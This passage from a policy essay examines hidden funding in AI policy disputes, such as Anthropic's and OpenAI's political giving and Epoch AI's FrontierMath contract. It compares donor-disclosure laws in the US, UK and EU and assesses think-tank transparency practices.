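Some of the confusion was avoidable. Anthropic's February announcement (2026) described the policies the company wanted to promote but did not mention any limit on election spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift that day as money for candidates. Transformer reported the limit in April, and Anthropic included it in the July announcement of its second gift. If Anthropic had disclosed the limit in February, the headline would probably have been different.

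The broader criticism did not depend on that mistake. In September the Campaign Legal Center counted Anthropic among the companies, executives and investors that had given more than $180 million to influence the midterms. Sledge, writing in October, mentioned the restriction but still treated Public First and Leading the Future as parts of one industry's attempt to buy influence. This view is partly justified, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education, the group can spend other donors' money on elections. Dario Amodei's personal gift of $1 million also went to the super PAC network, where Anthropic's restriction does not apply.

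Anthropic argues that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It also says that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models, which addresses the charge that it wants to burden smaller competitors. Its critics may still be right that it would benefit, for example if it already does what a law would force its largest rivals to start doing. Knowing who paid does not settle whether the funder would benefit, but it lets people argue about the company that actually paid.

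Accusations can also be too vague for a group to rebut by publishing its donor list. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that "allies" of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Payment by Anthropic would be a serious matter for a group that called itself independent. Money from a philanthropy whose leaders know Anthropic's executives would matter less, and shared opinions would hardly matter. The word "allies" can cover all three. Coefficient Giving has close ties to Anthropic's executives, so a group that openly takes its money can be truthful about its funding and still fit the description.

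### Whether anyone lost influence

Funding is the easiest form of influence to measure, and the accused groups that publish figures have not lost any. At the end of June, two months after Transformer criticised its secrecy, Public First Action told Axios that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Nobody can confirm the figure, because the donors are private. But Anthropic doubled its contribution to Public First Action three weeks after the story about Latino Victory Fund, and Public First Action's known transfers to its own super PACs rose from just over $11 million at the beginning of July to $24.3 million by November.

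Epoch's finances are easier to check. Coefficient Giving gave it $13.2 million between June 2022 and April 2024, before the FrontierMath dispute, and $34.6 million between March 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI hired Epoch again in 2026. That year, Google DeepMind also paid Epoch to evaluate one of its systems on FrontierMath, even though its rival OpenAI owned the test.

These figures are weak evidence about trust, because AI funding grew rapidly throughout the period and donors already shared the groups' aims. Conservative respondents in the tobacco survey similarly lost less trust in the foundation when they learned who funded it. Epoch might have grown faster without the dispute.

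A group can lose its sponsor when the funding is exposed. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon recount that after Greenpeace exposed ExxonMobil's funding of groups that denied climate change, the company stopped supporting the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had received $2 million from it. ExxonMobil still gave more than $2 million to other such groups in 2007.

Election results are a poor guide to how hidden sponsorship affects support for a cause. Public First's candidate in New York, Alex Bores, lost, but Stan notes that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the cause hardly suffered. In November, most of the Republicans backed by the two AI networks lost on the same night that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. None of these results can be traced to Public First Action's secrecy. Rutinel's primary can't show how voters react to exposure either, because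 the story appeared after they had voted.

Politicians have been more hostile, but mostly towards connections that were public. Curi reports that allies of President Trump have begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has long treated AI risk as a priority. Some Democrats have criticised Guardrails Alliance for opposing members of their own party. Curi nevertheless expected the safety movement's influence to grow. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by October, and one donor, the investor Jacob Eliosoff, said Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to give.

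If secrecy has harmed these groups, it has probably done so by driving away people who don't appear in financial records, such as the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch. The number who refused to write problems again would be a better measure of the damage than Epoch's income.

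## Transparency practices tested against the cases

American law did not require Epoch AI to tell its mathematicians who was paying for FrontierMath, and it did not require most of the other hidden sponsors in the AI disputes to be disclosed either. Advocacy groups can adopt funding rules that go further than the law, but some rules that sound strict would have made no difference in these cases.

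### What American law compels

Federal law mainly requires groups to name their donors when they spend money on elections, and even then donors can stay hidden by giving through an intermediary. Ballot measures have their own rules, which required the child-safety coalition's flyer to name OpenAI, as it did in fine print. Those rules apparently did not cover the coalition's later list of principles.

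Charities must also report the names of their major donors to the IRS on Schedule B, but the public does not see the names. A major donor usually gives more than $5,000 or, in some cases, more than 2% of the charity's total contributions, according to Soronen in *U.S. Supreme Court Strikes Down State Charity Donor Disclosure Requirement*. Most other nonprofits have not had to report these names since 2020, a change the Institute for Free Speech (2021) had long sought.

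The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 sets a stricter rule for foreign sponsorship. It requires people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign government or other foreign sponsor to register with the Justice Department, unless an exemption applies. Foreign governments gave more than $110 million over five years to 50 leading American think tanks, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. The institute, itself a think tank that opposes a militarised foreign policy, wants the department to explain more clearly what an unregistered think tank may do for such donors. The act does not cover American sponsors, so it would not have applied to OpenAI or, as far as anyone knows, to Public First Action's donors.

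### Why courts protect donors' names

American courts have been wary of forcing people to disclose their affiliations since *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had gone to court in 1956 to drive out the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organisation, and demanded the names of its members in the state. The NAACP showed that members had lost their jobs and faced threats when their names came out in the past. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to let the state have the list, reasoning that forcing people to reveal their ties to an advocacy group can restrict their freedom to associate as effectively as other government action. Two years later, in *Shelton v. Tucker*, it struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organisation they belonged to or gave money to.

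The U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) applied this reasoning to charities' large donors. California required charities that raised money in the state to send its attorney general their full Schedule B, the tax form that lists those donors. Two charities refused, arguing that their donors would be less likely to give and might face reprisals. The Court ruled for the charities by six votes to three. It accepted that California had an important interest in preventing fraud, but found that the state's investigators did not use the forms to start investigations and could obtain them by subpoena or audit letter. The Court required a government that demands donors' names to tailor the demand narrowly to its purpose, and found that California was collecting them in bulk for convenience.

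The justices said it made no difference that California did not intend to publish the names. According to the Institute for Justice (2021), which filed a brief supporting the charities, the state had also handled the forms so badly that anyone with an internet connection could easily find them.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested that the ruling could also affect the disclosure of campaign contributions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021). But California wanted the names to catch fraud, and they rarely helped, whereas election disclosure exists so that voters can judge who is speaking. A published list serves that purpose directly, which is why eight justices accepted it in *Citizens United*.

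The NAACP's case is also a poor precedent for most hidden sponsors. Its members needed secrecy to protect themselves from a hostile state government and violent neighbours. The child-safety coalition hid OpenAI's role from its own members, which protected nobody from reprisals.

### Tracing money to its original source

In November 2022, Arizona's voters passed the Voters' Right to Know Act to stop donors from hiding behind intermediaries. As the Arizona Supreme Court explains in *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the act covers groups that use donations to buy campaign advertising and other election media, once they spend more than $50,000 on statewide campaigns or $25,000 on smaller ones in an election cycle. Before spending a donation on campaign media, a group must notify the donor and wait 21 days, unless the donor agrees in writing sooner. Donors who object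 keep their privacy, and the group cannot spend their money on campaign media.

The group must then report everyone who contributed more than $5,000 of the money it used, including people who gave through an intermediary, and name the larger intermediaries. Its advertisements must list the top three original donors.

Under the act, a donor who gives money that came from someone else has to reveal the source only if the group asks in writing, and nothing expressly requires the group to ask. A group that would rather not know can presumably stay silent, as some people around the Congress for Cultural Freedom did. However, donors must keep records for five years, and the state's election commission can demand them.

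On 29 June 2026 the court rejected the broad challenge to the act, with three of the seven justices dissenting in part. One claim will go back to the trial court, according to a summary by the Arizona Supreme Court (2026). In that claim, two nonprofits and two anonymous donors argue that the act violates their own right to free speech because people who fear threats or harassment may stop giving.

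The Center for Arizona Policy, one of those nonprofits, complains in *Victory as Arizona Supreme Court Allows Prop 211 Challenge to Proceed* that the act exempts large technology companies, the media and labour unions. The act does leave out organisations that spend their own money. That is reasonable if the aim is to find hidden payers, because another Arizona law already requires the buyer of an advertisement to identify itself.

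A federal version of Arizona's act would have required disclosure of the larger donors behind the millions that Public First Action passed to its super PACs. Arizona cannot require this itself because federal law governs the financing of congressional races.

### Foreign sponsors in Britain and the European Union

Since 1 July 2025, Britain has required people to register if they try to influence its politics on the instructions of a foreign state. The UK government's *What is the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme?* describes a tier for political influence and an "enhanced" tier that covers a wider range of activities. The enhanced tier applies to Iran and Russia, according to the government's *UK launches Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*. People who fail to register can go to prison for up to two years under the political tier and five under the enhanced tier, Sims writes in the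 magazine *Security Matters*.

The public register had 11 entries by 5 March 2026, according to *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The scheme was eight months old, and the register omits most enhanced-tier entries, so the small number could reflect low compliance, little activity or slow processing.

Britain has no equivalent rule for domestic sponsors of policy research. In February 2026 a government spokeswoman told the House of Lords that each think tank should decide whether to declare its funding (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The next month a minister pointed out that electoral law already requires openness from think tanks that make political donations, campaign during elections or work with parties on regulated activity (Parallel Parliament, *Think Tanks*, 2026).

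The government had also asked Philip Rycroft to review foreign money in British politics, and in July it accepted all his recommendations. *The Rycroft Review* (UK government, 2026) describes a bill under which anyone receiving a political donation of more than £11,180 would have to consider whether the money came from an illegitimate source, and larger donors would have to sign a declaration. Rycroft wanted campaigners outside the parties to report their funding all year round, but the government promised only to consult on this because it did not want to burden ordinary campaign groups. Spotlight on Corruption's *Revving up after Rycroft* urges Britain's new ethics commission to take up Rycroft's points on think tanks and on enforcing the foreign-influence scheme.

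The European Union is still negotiating its own rules. Under a 2023 proposal, organisations that lobby for a non-EU government would have to register, and the public could see which country was paying, how much it paid each year and what it wanted. The European Parliament backed its version in November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions, according to its *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government*.

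The member states agreed their position on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Transparency of interest representation*, 2026). It would let each country set its own penalties and, under certain conditions, add stricter rules (The Brussels Times, *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns*, 2026). Talks with the Parliament come next.

Some campaigners for openness oppose the directive. Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, warns in its *TI EU statement on state of EU Defence of Democracy Directive* that governments such as Hungary's could use the directive to silence civil society. The group would prefer a register of everyone who lobbies, whoever pays them. Such a register would avoid singling out groups with foreign funding and would cover AI companies' domestic campaigns, which the present proposal does not.

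The CCF used an American intelligence agency's money to influence Europeans from an office in Paris, but the directive might not have covered its magazines, because it concerns attempts to influence laws and policies, and the Parliament's version excludes media services. The agency also deceived the people it was paying, so it would probably not have completed the form.

### Publishing a donor list

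Any group in the AI disputes could have published a list of its donors, with amounts and dates, without waiting for a law. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, publishes a complete list every year and almost always gives exact amounts. Improving a think tank's disclosure typically takes only a few hours, according to Transparify, which rates think tanks on their openness. The greater difficulty is that some donors may object.

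A sponsor list is more informative when it shows how much each sponsor gave and is updated promptly. The Council on Foreign Relations puts its top corporate members in a single "Gold" category that starts at $100,000, so a company that gives $100,000 looks the same as one that gives $10 million. If Epoch had updated a sponsor list once a year, OpenAI's name might have appeared only after the mathematicians had written their problems. A group that signs a large contract should therefore add the sponsor straight away.

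Groups also differ in which donors they allow to stay anonymous. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, grants anonymity to any donor who asks, unless the law forbids it. In 2022 it had three anonymous donors who each gave more than $500,000. The Brookings Institution considers requests from individuals and foundations case by case but refuses them from companies and governments. Under Brookings' rule, OpenAI could not have stayed off the child-safety coalition's list.

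The main AI groups in these disputes compare as follows:

| Organisation | Donors it names | Amounts and dates | Conditions on the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Grants of $70,000 or more; most company contracts | Yes, for grants | FrontierMath ownership and access, published after the dispute |
| Leading the Future | All, as the law requires | Yes | Not in its filings |
| Build American AI | None; Leading the Future is known to fund it | No | None public |
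| Public First Action | None; Anthropic announced its own gifts | Only Anthropic's gifts | Only Anthropic's ban on election spending |

Epoch is now the most open of the four, though it became so only after a scandal. Its $70,000 disclosure threshold is 14 times the one in Arizona's law, so a sponsor could still make a substantial grant without being listed. Transformer reports that Innovation Council Action, a new 501(c)(4) that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, also keeps its donors private. Donor secrecy is therefore common among groups with quite different views on regulation.

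### Naming the sponsor where people will see it

A group can name its sponsor in its first email to potential partners, on its homepage and at the start of any testimony. This takes only a sentence, but the group may lose some recruits. Josh Golin of Fairplay declined to join the child-safety coalition after learning of OpenAI's role, and others might have done the same. But people who decline an honest invitation can't complain that they were deceived, as the two members who resigned could.

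Witnesses before the US House of Representatives must fill in a form on possible conflicts of interest, but many ignore the requirement, according to the Quincy Institute. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute set a better example when he testified about a Pentagon drone programme and disclosed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, which all had a stake in it. The American Enterprise Institute publishes no list of donors, but a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed and Northrop for their support, so the audience learned more about its funding than they could have from its annual reports.

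In its June 2026 statement, OpenAI promised to be open about any future change in its approach to political giving and to argue for its policies in its own name. It did not commit to making the groups it funds name it as a sponsor when they recruit partners, which the coalition failed to do. A sponsor could write this requirement into every grant. Transparify urges donors to make financial openness a condition of future funding, and *FAQs*, by the British think tank rating project Who Funds You?, says many funders already insist on it.

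### Naming the source behind a conduit

The CCF could have published an honest list of donors with the Farfield Foundation at the top, and readers would still not have learned about the CIA's funding. To prevent this, a group has to ask each large institutional donor whether the money is its own and, if not, whose it is. The donor should answer in writing, as in the declaration that Britain plans to require from larger political donors.

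Transformer reports that the AI company Perplexity, which may not spend money on federal elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. The similar names make the link easy to guess, but a less obvious name would have hidden it.

A nonprofit that pools gifts from many people and passes some of the money to a super PAC may not know whose gifts it used. Arizona's notice-and-consent system solves this by making the nonprofit establish in advance which donors' money it may spend on campaigns. Public First Action should already be able to do something similar, because it has to keep Anthropic's gifts away from elections.

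A written declaration would not have stopped the CIA's paper foundations from lying, but it might have deterred some of the genuine foundations, because a wealthy family would have had to sign a false statement instead of just passing on a grant. The main drawback is paperwork, and a group that receives only a few large gifts would need few declarations.

### Publishing the terms of the grant

A grant agreement can give the sponsor ownership of the work, early access to it, a veto over publication or a say in choosing the staff. It can also prevent the funded group from naming the sponsor. Epoch's contract contained several of these terms, and if Epoch had published it, the mathematicians would have learned that OpenAI owned the problems they were writing.

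Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep parts of a contract private, such as a price or an unreleased product, but they have much less reason to hide their names. A group can refuse any clause that stops it from telling the people doing the work who the sponsor is, though the sponsor may then take its money elsewhere.

Many of the secretive think tanks that the Quincy Institute contacted said that their scholars had complete intellectual independence. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing who the funders are and what the funding agreements allow. Even with that information, they would miss informal influence. The CIA rarely told the student association what to say, but it helped to choose the people who ran it, and no one would have written that into a grant agreement.

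### Limiting one funder's share

A group can cap the share of its income that comes from any one funder, so that it could survive if that funder left. With a 50% cap, the group must raise at least one dollar elsewhere for each dollar it accepts from its largest funder. A 25% cap requires at least three dollars, and a 10% cap requires at least nine.

Anthropic had given a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action and its super PACs reported by the end of June. For its share to stay at a quarter after its second gift, other donors would have had to give a total of $120 million, about twice what they had given by the end of June.

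Caps are therefore expensive, and they do not reveal anything. They can encourage concealment, because a sponsor that has reached the limit can send more through an intermediary. The CIA spread its money across many foundations, so a cap would have seemed to work unless the group had also traced the money to its original source.

A group can depend entirely on one donor and still be open about it. The Berggruen Institute, which studies philosophy and governance, has a single funder, the Nicolas Berggruen Charitable Trust, yet it is one of the ten think tanks that the Quincy Institute scored highest for transparency. Its chief operating officer said that the donor valued openness and independence from outside donors. The score doesn't show whether the institute is independent of Berggruen.

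### Refusing interested money

Some organisations refuse money from anyone with a direct interest in their work. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, never accepts money from political parties, according to its *How we are funded*. It also publishes an annual account of its income, so readers have some way to check.

Without such an account, outsiders have to take the group's word. The American Enterprise Institute and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy both refuse foreign government money, according to the Quincy Institute, but neither names its donors. A group can also sincerely refuse money from a source and still receive it, as the student association did through CIA conduits its members did not know about.

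Refusing industry funding is also difficult in AI, where much of the money and expertise comes from companies. If Epoch had refused OpenAI's money, it might not have been able to build FrontierMath, and it would have had to decide whether to refuse other funders with links to the industry. A group that refuses only company money could still take a grant from Coefficient Giving, but one that also refuses funders close to AI executives might lose its main supporter.

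### Outside ratings

Raters try to embarrass secretive groups into changing. At Transparify, two people separately search each think tank's website and award it zero to five stars, and a third settles any disagreement. To get five stars, a think tank must list all its donors, how much they gave and which projects they paid for. To get four, it must list everyone who gave more than $5,000, grouped by amount into at least four precise brackets, and get no more than 15% of its money from anonymous donors.

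Public First Action would almost certainly fail that last test. As of April, the six people who had given directly to its super PACs had contributed at most $500,000 each, or $3 million in total. Even with Anthropic's $20 million, named donors accounted for well under half of the $80 million total reported two months later, unless many more came forward in between.

The Quincy Institute rates think tanks' transparency with five yes-or-no questions, including whether a think tank updates its donor list every year and whether any donor of $10,000 or more is anonymous. It found that 18 of 50 leading American think tanks revealed almost nothing about their donors. The institute gave itself four stars out of five. Its database covers only money from governments and military contractors, so it would not show a think tank's AI funding from any other source.

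The evidence on whether ratings change behaviour is mixed. Transparify says that think tanks are becoming more open, but the Quincy Institute notes that Transparify last updated its ratings in 2018. Six British think tanks that received the lowest grade, E, in 2019 received it again when openDemocracy, a news site, relaunched Who Funds You?, and three others had fallen to an E. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that only 35% of North American think tanks in a survey disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa.

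Raters also run short of money. After 2024, Who Funds You? stopped trying to assess as many think tanks as possible and now concentrates on the most influential and least open ones, according to its publication *The Ratings*. In October 2026 it added a grade, E*, for organisations that appear to have deliberately hidden their funding.

The raters mostly accept a published list of funders as accurate. Who Funds You? says in its FAQ that it does not know whether organisations are telling the truth. Neither it nor Transparify normally investigates a funder's own funders, so the CCF could have earned top marks by naming Farfield without disclosing who funded Farfield.

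### Which practices would have worked

The table shows whether each practice would have prevented the concealment. For the CCF, it assumes that Josselson and the CIA kept the secret while everyone else followed the practice honestly. "Blocks it" means the practice would have prevented the arrangement altogether.

| Practice | CCF | Child-safety coalition | Build American AI | Public First Action | FrontierMath |
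|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor list with amounts and dates | No | Yes, for people who looked | Donors yes, fake accounts no | Donors yes, Colorado gift no | Yes, for people who looked |
| Sponsor named in outreach and on campaign pages | No | Yes | Accounts yes, donors no | Colorado gift yes, donors no | Yes |
| Original source named behind a conduit | Yes, if foundations told the truth | No conduit | Donors yes, accounts no | Yes, if published before the vote | No conduit |
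| Grant terms published with the funder's name | No | Yes, for people who looked | Donors yes, accounts no | Donors yes, Colorado gift no | Yes, for people who looked |
| Cap on one funder's share | No | Blocks it | No | No | No |
| Refusal of interested money | No | Blocks it | Blocks it | Unknown | Blocks it |
| Outside rating | No | No | No | No | No |

The coalition and FrontierMath cases would have been the easiest to prevent. In both, the organisers knew who was paying and were already writing to the people they hadn't told, so they only had to add the sponsor's name. A donor list would have helped only if a busy charity director or mathematician had thought to look for it.

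Build American AI needed a rule for its contractors as well. Leading the Future said that vendors had acted without its knowledge, so a promise binding only its own staff would not have stopped them. A contract could require the vendor to identify the client on every account it runs. That would have prevented the fake "John Doomer" account from passing as a real extremist, because its profile would have named the industry group paying for it.

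Public First Action's payment in Colorado shows why the timing of disclosure matters. If Latino Victory Fund's advertisements had named Public First Action as a major donor, voters would have known about the payment before the primary instead of afterwards.

The Congress for Cultural Freedom is the hardest case because its sponsor, the CIA, was determined to deceive the group itself. Only the rule on disclosing original funding sources might have revealed the CIA, and only if a foundation passing on its money had refused to lie. Even if none had refused, the rule would have given people who suspected something a reason to ask, which many of them had avoided doing.

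### Objections to openness

The most serious objection to disclosing donors' names is that it could expose them to harassment. The Center for Arizona Policy cites the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as a reason to protect donors' names. Kirk was already famous, so his murder is weak evidence of the risk to people on a donor list, but donors to a controversial cause can reasonably be afraid. Attacks on Sam Altman's property show that AI can also provoke political violence.

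Arizona's law withholds a donor's name if there is a reasonable probability that publishing it would expose the donor or the donor's family to a serious risk of physical harm. This exemption would not help someone who feared being fired, as many NAACP members did. However, a donor who learns about the law in time can refuse to let the group use the gift for campaign media.

Voluntary rules can be more flexible. Brookings considers individuals' requests for anonymity but refuses companies', which protects the people most likely to be in danger. The Quincy Institute similarly wants Congress to require policy nonprofits to name corporate and government donors who give more than $10,000, but not private individuals. Individuals can be hidden sponsors too, as the reports about Musk suggest, so a group that allows exceptions should also limit the share of its money that comes from anonymous donors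 and publish the total.

Disclosing donors may also cost a group some donations. The Quincy Institute counted at least $14 million in anonymous contributions in 2023 to the 50 think tanks it tracked, or roughly $440,000 for each of the 32 that publish donor lists. Many would lose less than that, because some anonymous donors would agree to be named. But groups whose donors insist on secrecy may be the ones that publish no list, so a group like Public First Action could lose much more. Some of its supporters, including the Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, had already given to its super PACs under their own names.

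A group that discloses its donors may also be at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Alex Bores could campaign against Leading the Future's donors because their names were public, while nobody could do the same to most of Public First Action's. Who Funds You? complains that journalists sometimes call an open organisation "industry-funded" while repeating a secretive one's claim to be "independent". It wants them to point out when a group's funding is unclear. This would help, but it relies on reporters, and a disclosure law that covered every group would be a more complete solution. In the meantime, openness still has some benefit, because a policymaker who is less suspicious of a group to begin with is harder to sway with an accusation.

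A donor list can help expose hidden sponsorship even if only a few people read it carefully. The reporters who traced the CIA's conduits and those who traced Public First Action's anonymous money relied on public filings. Donor lists help such readers most, while a sponsor's name in an email or advertisement reaches everyone else.

Disclosing a sponsor lets other people decide how much to trust a group, but it does not make the group independent, as the dispute over Horizon's published grants showed. Cain's coin experiments suggest that disclosure can even make advice more biased. A group that wants to be independent as well as honest needs to be able to refuse its funder, which may mean capping contributions or turning money down.

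### What to adopt first

The easiest useful step is to name the sponsor and say what the sponsor does in every invitation, advertisement and campaign page, and to require contractors to do the same. The child-safety coalition needed only one sentence to disclose that OpenAI's lawyers had founded it and that OpenAI was its only funder. A group should also refuse any contract that prevents it from disclosing its sponsor.

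The next practice is a dated donor list that names all company and government donors. It takes a few hours and protects the group if someone later accuses it of having a secret sponsor. Groups that take money from other nonprofits should also ask them for a written statement of the original source, because those donors could otherwise conceal the real sponsor.

Caps and refusals cost far more and do little to reveal a hidden sponsor, so they make sense mainly for groups whose work depends on independence, such as those that test companies' models. A group cannot arrange an outside rating on its own, and a campaign that lasts a few weeks will probably be over before anyone rates it.
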